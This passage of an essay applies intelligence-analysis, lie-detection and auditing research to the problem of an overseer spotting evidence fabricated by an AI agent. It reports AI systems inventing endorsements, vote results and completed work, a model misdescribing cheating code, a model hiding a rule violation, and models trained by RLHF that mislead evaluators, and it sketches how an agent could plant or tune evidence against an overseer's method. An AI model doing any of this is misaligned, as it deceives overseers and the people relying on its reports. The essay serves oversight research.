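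*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes an earlier experiment that fits Heuer's prediction. In 1989 Martin Tolcott and colleagues gave pairs of US Army analysts 45 reports about where an enemy would attack. The reports supported the two most likely routes equally, but the analysts generally became more confident in whichever route they had chosen first. They gave less weight to reports that contradicted their choice, and sometimes dismissed them as deliberate deception.

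Heuer recommended writing out a full set of hypotheses, asking which evidence would distinguish between them, and appointing a small staff to argue the case for deception when the question was too large for one analyst. He had less faith in collecting more information, because experiments showed that it usually makes people more confident without making them more accurate. His doubt seems right for additional reports from channels the deceiver controls, but less convincing for a report from an independent channel. Heuer also acknowledged that some new information can be highly diagnostic.

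Analysts also use checklists to assess whether an adversary has a motive, an opportunity and the means to deceive, and whether it has deceived before. The answers help them estimate the starting probability that ACH leaves out. For the refusal test, an overseer could establish opportunity and means from the agent's access permissions, but motive and past practice are harder to judge.

### What a deceiver has to hide

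Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, argue that ordinary analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) can make analysts easier to deceive. It encourages them to ask how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence, but not how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. A deceiver can exploit this by faking something that usually accompanies an action but is not essential to it. Their modified version adds hypotheses about deception and uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false.

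One experiment tested a structured method on the Battle of Midway. In June 1942 the Japanese navy planned to invade Midway Island in the Pacific and destroy the remaining American aircraft carriers. American codebreakers had reconstructed more than 90 per cent of the plan, and the carriers were waiting near the island, while false radio traffic suggested that they were still in the South-west Pacific. The Americans ambushed the Japanese fleet, which lost four carriers.

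Stech and Elsässer listed what the Japanese knew beforehand and compared it with three hypotheses: the Americans would be surprised and respond to the invasion, as the Japanese expected; they would be surprised and stay away; or they would be waiting in ambush.

| Items counting against each hypothesis | Surprised, respond | Surprised, stay away | Waiting in ambush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ACH | 9 | 6 | 7 |
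| Modified ACH | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Ordinary analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) would have given the Japanese good reason to doubt their plan. But it favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which would have led them to the wrong alternative, that the Americans would stay away. Under the modified version, the ambush hypothesis comes out ahead by one item of evidence. Both margins are too small to mean much.

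Stech and Elsässer then put the evidence into a Bayesian network, with starting probabilities of 9 per cent for the ambush and 70 per cent for the expected American response. Adding the evidence in the order it arrived, they calculated the probability of an ambush as 10 per cent in April, 70 per cent in May and 98 per cent by 3 June. But they chose the input probabilities 62 years after the battle, knowing how it had ended. Japanese officers had also considered all three hypotheses in their exercises before the battle. They dismissed the problems one at a time, and a better matrix might not have changed their minds.

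The more useful part of the method is searching for observations that a deceiver would have to prevent. Stech and Elsässer's software calculates a likelihood ratio for each possible observation, and sorts the observations into those the deceiver must hide, those worth faking, and those that are uninformative to the target. At Midway, the Americans could fake radio traffic from the South-west Pacific, but they had to hide the absence of carriers there. The Japanese sighted no carriers in the region after 17 May, although the radio traffic continued. Stech and Elsässer suggest that a Japanese feint towards Australia or New Guinea might have exposed the trick, because real carriers would probably have responded. The Americans also had to keep the Japanese from observing Midway, so they shot down the reconnaissance aircraft that came near it.

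An overseer of the refusal test could use the same approach. The agent can easily produce a log, a data file and a chart, so these are weak evidence that the test took place. If the agent never ran the test, it must hide that the new model's server received no requests. If the agent cannot write to the server's own records, the overseer should therefore check those records before rereading the log.

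Stech and Elsässer also try to separate coordinated deception from isolated faults. An analyst may not be able to tell fog from a smokescreen in a single satellite image, or a greedy informant from a double agent in a single report. Over many reports, isolated faults should form no pattern, whereas a coordinated deception should be highly consistent. Following R. V. Jones, they advise comparing how much the data vary as well as their average, because invented data may vary too little. This comparison could catch a careless fabricator, though an AI agent could copy the normal amount of variation from old test files.

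Their list of warning signs is less helpful. It includes both "inappropriate consistencies" and "inexplicable anomalies", as well as missing components and too many components of the wrong kind. Nearly any large set of genuine records would contain one of these. Without a count of how often the signs appear in honest cases, an analyst cannot tell how strongly they suggest deception.

### Trials of ACH

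Experiments on ACH began with Robert Folker, a US Air Force master sergeant, who tested structured methods on intelligence analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that he concluded analysis would benefit from more structure. But according to Cheikes and colleagues, the method helped his analysts find the right answer to one problem and made no difference on another.

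Cheikes and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, tested ACH on a larger body of evidence. They gave 24 employees 60 items of evidence about an explosion that killed sailors on the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989, and half the participants used ACH. There were three possible causes: a crew member had rammed powder into the gun too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. The researchers ordered the items so that the early ones favoured ramming and sabotage, but the full set contained the least evidence against friction.

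Participants who used ACH properly should have favoured friction, but on average both groups still thought ramming was the most likely cause. Those using ACH raised their confidence in friction from 23 to 32 points out of 100, while the others lowered theirs slightly, from 30 to 28.5. With only 12 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also measured how far people's existing beliefs affected their ratings of new evidence. Among participants with no experience of intelligence analysis, the correlation between belief and later ratings was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it, a large improvement but one based on only 12 people. Among experienced analysts, the correlation was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, which was not a statistically significant difference. ACH may therefore help beginners weigh evidence more evenly, but the experiment could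 not show whether it made anyone more accurate, because nobody knows what caused the explosion.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, and Mandel and colleagues (2018) report different results from the same experiment, in which the task had a right answer. The participants were 50 British analysts on a training course, with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day of training in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and then used the method. The others worked however they liked.

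The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives the Conda tribe the highest probability, 46 per cent, if the characteristics are treated as independent.

| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
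| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which items best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177 per cent | 154 per cent |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |

The four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent. ACH users did worse on this and had a larger average error, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives no firm evidence that ACH did harm, and no sign that it improved accuracy. Neither group did well compared with random guessing, which would have picked the right tribe a quarter of the time.

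ACH did help analysts rate how useful each characteristic was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for analysts who didn't use ACH. But those who rated the evidence well were hardly more accurate in their conclusions. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH gets analysts to consider each item separately, but gives them a poor rule for combining the items.

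The rule also lets small differences in scoring change the result. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. All three score A at −5, but they may score B at −6, −5 or −3, depending on how readily each uses the −2 mark. They would then rank the hypotheses in three different ways.

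Both groups' estimates improved when the researchers rescaled each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaged them across analysts. With all 50 analysts, this cut the average error by 61 per cent, and averaging as few as three people gave much of the benefit. This could help where analysts make different mistakes, but it would do little about a fabricated log that all of them had read, because averaging does not remove a shared error.

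### Evidence from uncertain sources

Karvetski and Mandel's experiment came closer to ordinary intelligence work. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online, who were not analysts, and asked them to judge whether people suspected of painting graffiti were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases contained a background check and reports from two informants, with each informant graded for reliability and each report for credibility. Before seeing the cases, participants gave the probability they attached to each grade, so the researchers could compare their later judgments with what Bayes' rule implied.

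ACH users' judgments were no closer to Bayes' rule than those of the other participants. ACH users were also slightly less consistent when two cases had the same structure but different details, with an average discrepancy of 22 points compared with 18 for the others. That difference was on the border of statistical significance.

How ACH users treated worthless evidence is more relevant to fabrication. A report with a 50 per cent chance of being true should not favour either hypothesis, but ACH users gave it about 30 per cent of the weight of a certain report. Karvetski and Mandel point out that three informants who are right half the time could therefore cancel out one completely reliable informant on the other side. The researchers did not measure this in the group without ACH, which may have made the same mistake. Even so, an overseer who gave some weight to every file could let three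 files from the agent outweigh one contrary server record.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users saw two items of evidence that always agreed, so the second added nothing to the first. The users tended to rate the items as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the repetition more obvious. Each row in an ACH matrix looks like a separate piece of evidence, whoever wrote it, and a fabricator can add any number of rows.

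### How fair the trials were

Defenders of ACH can reasonably argue that these experiments did not test the method at its best. The British analysts had half a day of training, and only five of the 25 who used ACH followed its central rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Most also counted the evidence in favour, and only one scored the evidence consistently. Dhami and colleagues accept that their results describe ACH as people actually use it, and call for tests of the method as Heuer designed it. Partial use may be hard to avoid, though. Even the British Ministry of Defence's handbook teaches a different method, in which analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

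Following the rule would not have solved the tribe problem. If a characteristic counts against a tribe when fewer than half its members match the captured man, five characteristics count against each of Acanda, Bango and Conda, and seven against Dengo. A careful user of ACH would therefore have ended with a three-way tie. Breaking it required the population shares, which ACH does not use. Defenders of ACH could fairly object that the researchers chose a problem that exposed this weakness. But the weakness also matters when judging whether someone has fabricated the evidence, because the answer depends heavily on how common fabrication is.

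The other main objection is that the tasks were artificial, because real analysts rarely know all the hypotheses or have exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason for ACH to help with difficult problems if it does not help with easy ones. This is not fully convincing, because the matrix is partly meant to help people keep track of more evidence than they can remember, and 12 characteristics on a sheet of paper hardly test that. The *Iowa* experiment, with 60 items, did find some benefit for beginners. The staged fire at Rabta also counts in the method's favour.

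### The missing deceiver

None of these trials included a deceiver who adapted to the method. The *Iowa* evidence contained conflicting expert opinions, but nobody had planted them. The British analysts read that the captured man had taken a truth serum, a detail the researchers added to remove worries about deception. Karvetski and Mandel used unreliable informants, but told participants to assume that the informants had never communicated and that the items were independent. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues gave 161 university students and staff the same kind of evidence, laid out as an ACH matrix, a matrix with the hypotheses in rows, or text. The researchers had already marked which items were consistent with which hypotheses and how credible they were, so participants did not have to consider who had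 written them.

The trials therefore provide some evidence about how people combine honest or randomly unreliable evidence, but very little about how they would do against an opponent. An opponent who knew the method could use several tactics that no participant faced. It could focus on planting evidence that contradicts the true explanation, since the method gives no weight to evidence that supports the opponent's own story. It could add one or two weak contradictions to that story to make the evidence look natural. It could also plant evidence against the control hypothesis, such as a record showing that it had no permission to edit the log.

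AI assistance might not remove this advantage. An assistant could fill in a matrix of 60 items in seconds and apply the same standard to every row, which would avoid the inconsistent scoring in the British experiment. But consistent scoring is also easier to predict. An agent with access to the same assistant could run its invented files through the matrix, see which hypothesis ranked first, and change the files before the overseer saw them.

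A fair test would pay some participants to deceive others who were using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and would let the deceivers see how their evidence scored under the method. It would also need honest cases that looked equally suspicious, because otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by calling everything a fabrication.

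## Experiments on consistency as a sign of lying

The trials of ACH did not include a deceiver, but psychologists have run hundreds of experiments that do. In most of them, some participants, usually college students, tell the truth about an opinion or an event while others lie, and a second group judges who is lying. Because the researchers told participants whether to lie, they can count both the lies that judges missed and the truths they mistook for lies, which historians of intelligence work can rarely do.

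### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges with no special training or aids. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. They judged 47 per cent of the lies and 39 per cent of the truths to be lies, so they were only about 1.2 times as likely to call a statement a lie when it was one as when it was true.

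Researchers nearly always use equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes these data to examine the effects of that practice. False alarms matter more when lies are rare. If an AI fabricated 50 of 1,000 reports and an overseer did as well as the average judge, the overseer would catch about 24 fabrications and wrongly reject about 370 honest reports.

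People who judge honesty for a living detect lies no better than anyone else, and accuracy varies little across settings. The reference article *Deception Detection Accuracy* reports similar results for written text, which is how most of an AI's evidence reaches an overseer.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested two explanations for these poor results. One is that people look for the wrong signs, such as averted eyes. The other is that lying leaves few signs to find. They used the lens model, a method for studying how people judge something they cannot see from cues that they can. It breaks the accuracy of the judgments, expressed as a correlation, into three factors:

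0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The 0.21 is the correlation between lying and being judged a liar, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. The 0.36 measures how well the cues predict lying, and the 0.63 measures how well the same cues predict the judges' verdicts. The 0.93 measures how closely the judges' use of the cues matches the cues' real value. It is close to 1, so people mostly rely on the right cues, but the cues are weak. Even someone who used them perfectly would reach a correlation of only 0.36, whereas in research on other kinds of judgment the cues predict the right answer with an average correlation of 0.80.

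Hartwig and Bond calculated the 0.93 from the other three figures because nobody had measured it directly. They had to assume that the errors in predicting lies were unrelated to the errors in predicting verdicts. If these errors were slightly related, as they are in other fields, the figure would be between 0.73 and 0.86, which still favours the second explanation.

In surveys, people in 51 of 58 countries named averted eyes most often as the sign of a liar. But eye contact had little to do with whom people judged to be lying. They were influenced more by whether a story was implausible or short of detail, and liars' stories do tend to be slightly less plausible and less detailed. An AI can supply as much plausible detail as an overseer could want.

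### The consistency heuristic

The *consistency heuristic* is the belief that consistent accounts are true and inconsistent ones false. Lawyers use it when they ask a witness why the story has changed. *Veracity is in the eye of the beholder* (Hudson, Vrij and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which 90 per cent of untrained judges said they had used consistency to decide whether written statements were true.

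People who use consistency to judge whether someone is lying can disagree about whether the same accounts are consistent. In a 2000 experiment, Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall showed 125 people three interviews with the same suspect. Of the 78 who cited consistency as a reason for their verdict, 38 said the suspect's accounts were consistent and 40 said they were inconsistent.

Part of the confusion is that "consistency" can mean either that two accounts share many details or that they don't contradict each other. Researchers count the details that a second account repeats, leaves out, adds or contradicts. Two accounts with few details in common may still be internally consistent if neither contradicts the other. In *Come lie with me*, Sakrisvold (2022) varied overlap and contradiction separately in written stories about a suspect and an alibi witness. People found the pair less believable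 when their statements contradicted each other, but not when the statements merely had little in common.

Hudson and colleagues tested this heuristic by interviewing people twice, a week apart, about a memorable event that was either real or invented. Trained coders found no significant difference between the true and false accounts in the amount of detail or in any of the four kinds of consistency. The researchers then showed 285 other people four pairs of transcripts each. These judges tended to believe the accounts that seemed consistent to them and were right 50.9 per cent of the time. They recognised 66 per cent of the true accounts, which implies that they recognised about 36 per cent of the false ones.

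One result gave the heuristic some support. Judges rated the true accounts as more consistent overall, although they did not rate them higher on the four components. The experiment used only 16 pairs of transcripts, so a few unusual ones could have produced this result. The judges also had little idea what had swayed them, since the cues they said they valued were mostly unrelated to the cues that predicted their verdicts. An overseer who sincerely explains why a report looked trustworthy may therefore be wrong about the reason.

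### Why liars can agree more than honest people

Two liars can agree more closely than two people telling the truth. In 1994 Willem Wagenaar and a colleague sent six pairs of people to the zoo and asked six other pairs to invent a visit. When the researchers interviewed everyone separately, the liars' accounts matched more closely. Agreement was about half as likely between truth-tellers as between liars (a likelihood ratio of about 0.5), so it was evidence of lying.

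Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson (2003), in *Partners in crime*, found the same with ten pairs who had eaten lunch together and ten who only said they had. They interviewed each person twice and found only three direct contradictions between anyone's first and second accounts. The honest people added more new details the second time. Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson (2003), in *Deception among pairs*, showed these interviews to 120 students, whose accuracy was modest. *Partners under pressure* (2017), by Sakrisvold and two colleagues, again found that lying pairs were considerably more consistent than honest ones. Both kinds of pair agreed less about minor details, but the honest pairs' agreement fell much further.

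Granhag and Strömwall attribute this to how the two groups prepare. Liars know that a changing story looks suspicious, so they settle on a script and repeat it. Honest people rarely prepare, because they expect the truth to be obvious. They reconstruct the event from memory each time, forgetting some things and recalling others. Two honest witnesses will also have noticed different things. *The interaction of truthful and deceptive information* (2019) cites an experiment in which 45 per cent of liars, but only 8 per cent of truth-tellers, said they had tried to stay consistent. Many of the liars had also repeated themselves less in the true parts of their accounts, so that inconsistencies in the false parts would not stand out.

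The effect depends on the liars' skill and on whether they have time to prepare. Lying pairs of children agree less than honest pairs, probably because children are worse at coordinating a story. Adults also contradict themselves more when they lie in answer to rapid questions on a computer. Among the experiments on pairs, the result most favourable to the heuristic came from children aged eight to ten, and even there agreement had a likelihood ratio of only 2.

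Like the liars in these experiments, the agent in the refusal test has a script, the data file, which it can consult before every answer. But an honest agent's log and data file should also agree almost perfectly, unlike the honest diners' accounts, because both would be records of the same run, made as it happened. An overseer therefore cannot take agreement between an AI's files as a sign of lying, even if agreement between two people describing a lunch could perhaps be one.

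### Questions and evidence that liars do not expect

Because the natural signs of lying are weak, Hartwig and Bond recommend increasing the differences between how liars and honest people behave. Two of the most successful methods exploit gaps in the liar's preparation.

The first is to ask unexpected questions. Vrij (2015), in *Deception Detection*, describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues separately interviewed both members of pairs who had visited a restaurant together or were pretending that they had. Answers to expected questions, such as what they had done there, did not distinguish the liars from the honest pairs. The researchers also asked each person to sketch the restaurant's layout, which nobody expected. The honest pairs' sketches were more alike, and the researchers classified 80 per cent of the people correctly by scoring this overlap alone. Human judges looking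 at the same sketches might not have done as well. The liars' answers also overlapped less on unexpected questions than on expected ones, while the honest pairs agreed equally well on both.

This method needs people who cannot confer and do not know the real layout. *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, a thesis by Haneen Deeb, tested it on people who did know the layout. All 144 participants had visited the restaurant they later used as an alibi, for either ten minutes or thirty seconds, and then drew it in two interviews. Liars who had no warning of the drawing task were as consistent as truth-tellers, and liars who had been told about it in advance drew more details than truth-tellers.

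Questions that are merely difficult have a weaker effect. In another experiment by Vrij and colleagues, observers detected 60 per cent of lies when suspects told their stories in reverse order and 42 per cent when they told them normally. The idea is that lying already takes mental effort, so liars have less to spare for a second task. But 42 per cent is unusually low, and 60 per cent is not far above what untrained judges usually manage. When Sakrisvold asked pairs of people about their alibis, using questions designed to help them remember more, honest and lying pairs responded in much the same way.

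In the second method, the *Strategic Use of Evidence*, the interviewer holds back what they know until the suspect has given an account. In a typical experiment, some participants steal a wallet from a briefcase in a shop, while others move the briefcase as they look for a film. Both groups leave fingerprints on the briefcase. If the interviewer mentions the prints first, a thief can say that he moved the briefcase to reach the shelf. If the interviewer first asks what he did in the shop, the thief will often avoid mentioning the briefcase or deny touching it. An innocent person usually mentions it because they have no reason to hide it.

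Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested the technique at a Swedish police academy in 2006. Of the 41 trainees who had learned it, 35 (85 per cent) correctly judged whether their suspect had stolen a wallet, compared with 23 of the 41 who had not (56 per cent). The groups are small, but the difference is large, and the trained group's result is well above what people usually achieve by watching and listening.

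The interviewer should also rule out innocent explanations before revealing any evidence. If the suspect has already said that he never went near the briefcase and that nobody else could have left his prints there, he cannot easily explain the prints later. In some versions, the interviewer then reveals the evidence gradually. He might first say that he has information about a recent visit to the central station, and only later that a camera recorded the suspect collecting a package there. This tempts liars to adjust their stories at each step and so contradict what they said before.

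The contradictions in these experiments do expose liars, but they appear because the interviewer has a source of evidence that the suspect cannot alter and does not know about. When interviewers in the wallet experiment disclosed the evidence early, liars were as consistent with it as innocent people.

### Checkable details and known incentives

Liars also tend to avoid giving details that others could check. Vernham, Vrij and colleagues (2020), in *Applying the verifiability approach to deception detection in alibi witness situations*, asked pairs of people to show that they had completed a mission together. In the lying pairs, one person had done the mission alone while the other committed a mock theft. When the members of each pair wrote separate statements, the honest pairs included more checkable details showing that they had been together.

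In a related series of experiments, researchers used 64 short alibis written by students in Amsterdam. The true alibis contained an average of 8.3 checkable details, such as a card payment or a meeting with a named person, compared with 3.5 in the false ones. In the largest experiment with these alibis, people who rated how truthful each statement was rated the true and false ones almost the same. People who rated only how checkable each statement was rated the true ones 1.2 standard deviations higher on average. Ratings of the amount of detail distinguished true alibis from false ones nearly as well.

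Nobody in that experiment checked the details. The ratings worked because the liars had been cautious about giving checkable details, perhaps because they feared that someone would check them. A liar who expects no check, or who can control its result, has no reason to be cautious. The refusal-test log contains 400 timestamps and 400 transcripts, so a reader who rated it for checkable detail would give it a very high score.

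The most accurate judges in any of these experiments hardly needed to consider the story. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) asked 32 students to describe a school course they had loved or hated. They first told each student that saying they liked the course would let them leave at once and saying they disliked it would mean watching a clock for another 15 minutes, or the reverse. All 32 gave the answer that let them leave, which was a lie for half of them. Other students then judged who had lied, and the information they were given varied between experiments.

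| What the judges saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| The incentive, then the speaker with sound | 99 per cent |
| The incentive only | 97 per cent |
| The speaker only, with sound | 58 per cent |
| The speaker only, without sound | 51 per cent |
| The incentive, then the speaker without sound | 76 per cent |

The last row is the most surprising. The silent video contained almost no useful information, and the judges would have done much better by ignoring it. Bond and colleagues think the idea that behaviour reveals lying is so attractive that people rely on behaviour even when they have a better cue. Similarly, an overseer could know that an agent had a strong reason to invent a result, yet give more weight to how well its charts match.

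Bond and colleagues acknowledge that few real incentives are so powerful, and that judges often don't know what those incentives are. They also give a case in which knowing the incentive would not help. A defendant on trial for murder has a strong reason to deny the crime whether or not he committed it.

### Auditors reading false accounts

Auditors resemble AI overseers more than interrogators do, because the company under audit prepares most of the documents they read. Johnson, Grazioli and Jamal gave 24 partners in international accounting firms four cases about real companies. The partners did not know that all four companies had committed financial fraud. Many missed the manipulations, but a few detected them consistently.

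The researchers suggest that the few successful auditors drew on what they knew about deception from everyday life, because auditors meet fraud too rarely at work to get much practice at spotting it. An auditor who does this asks what the managers might want readers to believe, and whether an odd figure would help persuade them. The approach is promising because it does not depend on finding a contradiction. But since all four companies were frauds, these cases don't show how often it would raise false alarms.

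A later experiment included honest companies. In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, Hobson and colleagues gave experienced auditors extracts from chief executives' conference calls with investors. The auditors judged the fraudulent companies less accurately than the honest ones, unless the researchers had first told them that signs of mental discomfort in speech can help reveal deception. Audit students who received the same advice did no better than chance.

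The researchers' explanation is that experienced auditors have learned not to raise false alarms. One of them, Peecher, told the Illinois News Bureau that auditors get "quite limited rewards for suspecting or finding fraud" and worry about their reputations. New auditors, by contrast, see fraud where there is none. People who review AI work could develop either habit. A reviewer whose first ten accusations were wrong may hesitate to make another, especially if each one delayed a colleague's project.

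### Which conditions an overseer can create for an AI

An overseer can easily separate AI systems by running two copies of a model that cannot communicate. But two people inventing a restaurant draw different rooms partly because they have different imaginations, and two copies of one model may invent the same room. Methods that cross-examine AI debaters or question separated AI systems would have to account for this. In the refusal test, both copies could also read the data file, which would make it easier for them to give matching answers.

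Surprise is harder to preserve. Deeb's liars drew better than honest people once they were warned, and an AI developer may reuse the same review questions on successive versions of a model. Descriptions of the interview techniques are also public, so they may well be in a model's training data. The overseer can still vary the questions, but should not assume that an unusual question will surprise the model.

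Hidden evidence is probably the most useful of these conditions, and an overseer can use it if the new model's server keeps records that the agent cannot read or alter. Before mentioning the records, the overseer could ask the agent when it sent the first request, how long the run lasted, and whether it used any other server or had any trouble with logging. If the agent invented the test, its account will conflict with a server record that shows no requests, and its earlier answers will have ruled out the excuses it might have offered. The Allied double agents relied on such excuses when real divisions turned up in the wrong place. The method fails if the agent can read or alter the records or suspects that somebody keeps them.

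Developers can know more about an AI's incentives than a police officer knows about a suspect's, because they choose what training rewards, but they do not necessarily know what goals the training produced. The agent in the refusal test also has the same kind of incentive as the murder defendant, since reporting a completed test brings approval whether or not the test took place. A laboratory could weaken the incentive to fabricate by giving equal credit for reporting that the test could not be run. That might reduce false reports, but it would not help an overseer recognise them.

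The experiments cannot show how well these methods would work on an AI, because the most successful questioning techniques rely on human weaknesses. People forget what they said a week ago, find it tiring to tell a false story in reverse order, and struggle to draw a floor plan of a restaurant for a lunch they invented. A system that can reread its own files and compute one account from another may have none of these difficulties. It may have other weaknesses, but interviews with students about restaurants could not reveal them.

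The human liars were also mostly amateurs. They lied about unimportant matters because a researcher told them to, and they usually had a few minutes to prepare and only one attempt. An AI could revise its account many times before presenting it. The mock thieves also couldn't remove their fingerprints from the police file, whereas an AI agent may have written the records used to check its account.

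## Fabrication by AI systems and whether people notice it

Researchers told the liars in those experiments to lie. AI systems have invented test results and endorsements, and reported work they had not done, without being told to. The cases that people caught show what such fabrication looks like to an overseer, but not how many fabrications went undetected. Measuring that requires an experiment in which the researchers know the right answers and the people judging do not.

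### Invented endorsements, votes and results

The AI Village is a long-running project in which AI agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they talk in a group chat. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes the falsehoods that the project's staff noticed while running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours.

As part of a goal to reduce global poverty, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities about it. Only Heifer International answered, and it turned the tool down twice, in separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that Heifer had read and reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. Over dozens of emails, the agents exaggerated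 further, claiming that Heifer found the tool valuable, that a senior director had tested it, and eventually that Heifer was "deploying globally".

Most of this agreement between agents came from one misreading, much as Curveball's hundred reports came from one informant. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet independently produced roughly the same embellishments as Claude Haiku 4.5, so two models from one company may invent the same thing even when neither copies the other.

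The claims about Heifer varied between emails, but a charity that received only one email could not have known that, and would have had to ask Heifer to check the claim. Tekofsky could see the original refusals, and also found that Opus 4.1's memory file contained both the refusal and the claim of validation, so the agent had access to the truth each time it wrote.

In another project, the agents promoted a puzzle game to journalists, this time with no misread reply to build on. Most of them began with accurate emails but started making up claims after five to ten. They invented teachers who used the game every day, testimonials from those teachers, and usage figures. When one agent added figures, its written reasoning mentioned only that growth numbers would "demonstrate relevance". The agents also invented most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen of the roughly 300 messages in the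 two campaigns reached anyone.

OpenAI's o3 had taken charge of organising an event when people watching the project asked for a public ballot on whether it should stay in charge. When asked for the result, o3 announced one in its own favour without checking. Rereading the announcement would not have exposed the fabrication, because a single made-up result can't contradict itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked at the ballots and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3. The same Claude model later reported sending outreach emails and setting up web pages for its online shop, and a member of the public wrote to tell it that none of this had happened.

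System cards, which AI companies publish to describe a new model's behaviour, contain a closer parallel to the refusal-test log. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, earlier Claude models often wrote out commands and results as though a database or another program had run them, when nothing had. Mythos Preview instead wrote that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. Invented results can look exactly like real ones, because both are text in a transcript. But the overseer's software determines which tools a model has, so overseers could immediately identify invented results from a record kept by that software.

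### A false account of real code

In the most instructive case for overseers, a model misdescribed its work to someone who was looking for cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 through a benchmark of tasks that tempt a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of attempts on average, and hardly ever on most tasks. The next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30 per cent.

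At first peralice skimmed the attempts that the benchmark's grader had marked as cheating, read Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions, and suspected that the grader had bugs. A closer look at the code showed that the grader was right. The numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and the differences changed what the solutions did.

The descriptions were plausible enough to make a sceptical expert blame a working instrument. CIA analysts made a similar mistake when they believed Curveball and explained away the satellite image of a wall. The model wrote both the description and the code, so an overseer might have counted both as channels the model controlled and expected them to agree. But the code had to take the shortcut, so the model could not make it match a description of an honest solution without losing the benefit of cheating. An overseer may therefore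 learn more from the part of the work that has to produce the result than from any account of it, even when the AI wrote both. peralice calls the findings very tentative because the work took only a couple of days.

People detected other fabrications because they could read the model's written reasoning. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an apparently working agent, taken from an official tutorial and built on Google's Gemini 3. After a tool returned an unexpected response, the model recognised an explicit rule and a way to comply with it, but broke the rule and concealed this from the user with plausible justifications. In its reasoning, the model discussed the concealment and what an evaluator would be able to see.

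| Fabrication | Contradictions in it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A charity's endorsement | Different claims in different emails | The charity's refusals, still on record |
| A vote in o3's favour | None | A count of the votes |
| Emails and web pages for a shop | None mentioned | Someone who looked for them |
| Fable 5.2's account of its code | None mentioned | The code |
| Gemini 3's hidden rule violation | None visible to the user | The model's written reasoning |

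In all five cases, someone exposed the false statement by looking at a record it had not changed, not by comparing the AI's statements with one another.

### An experiment on training for approval

Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second rates highly. This rewards correct answers only to the extent that raters can recognise them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, even when nobody asks the model to mislead.

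The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a short program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write their own tests and run the program. The evaluators judged 250 questions for each task and earned more for correct decisions. They did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

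For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two training signals, one that imitated people's ratings of similar arguments and another that imitated the preferences of users of a public website that compares chatbots. For the programming task, the signal rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in a standard set, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests themselves.

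| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9 → 58.5 per cent | 41.0 → 65.1 per cent |
| Reading, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8 → 48.2 per cent | 46.7 → 70.2 per cent |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3 → 45.7 per cent | 29.6 → 47.9 per cent |

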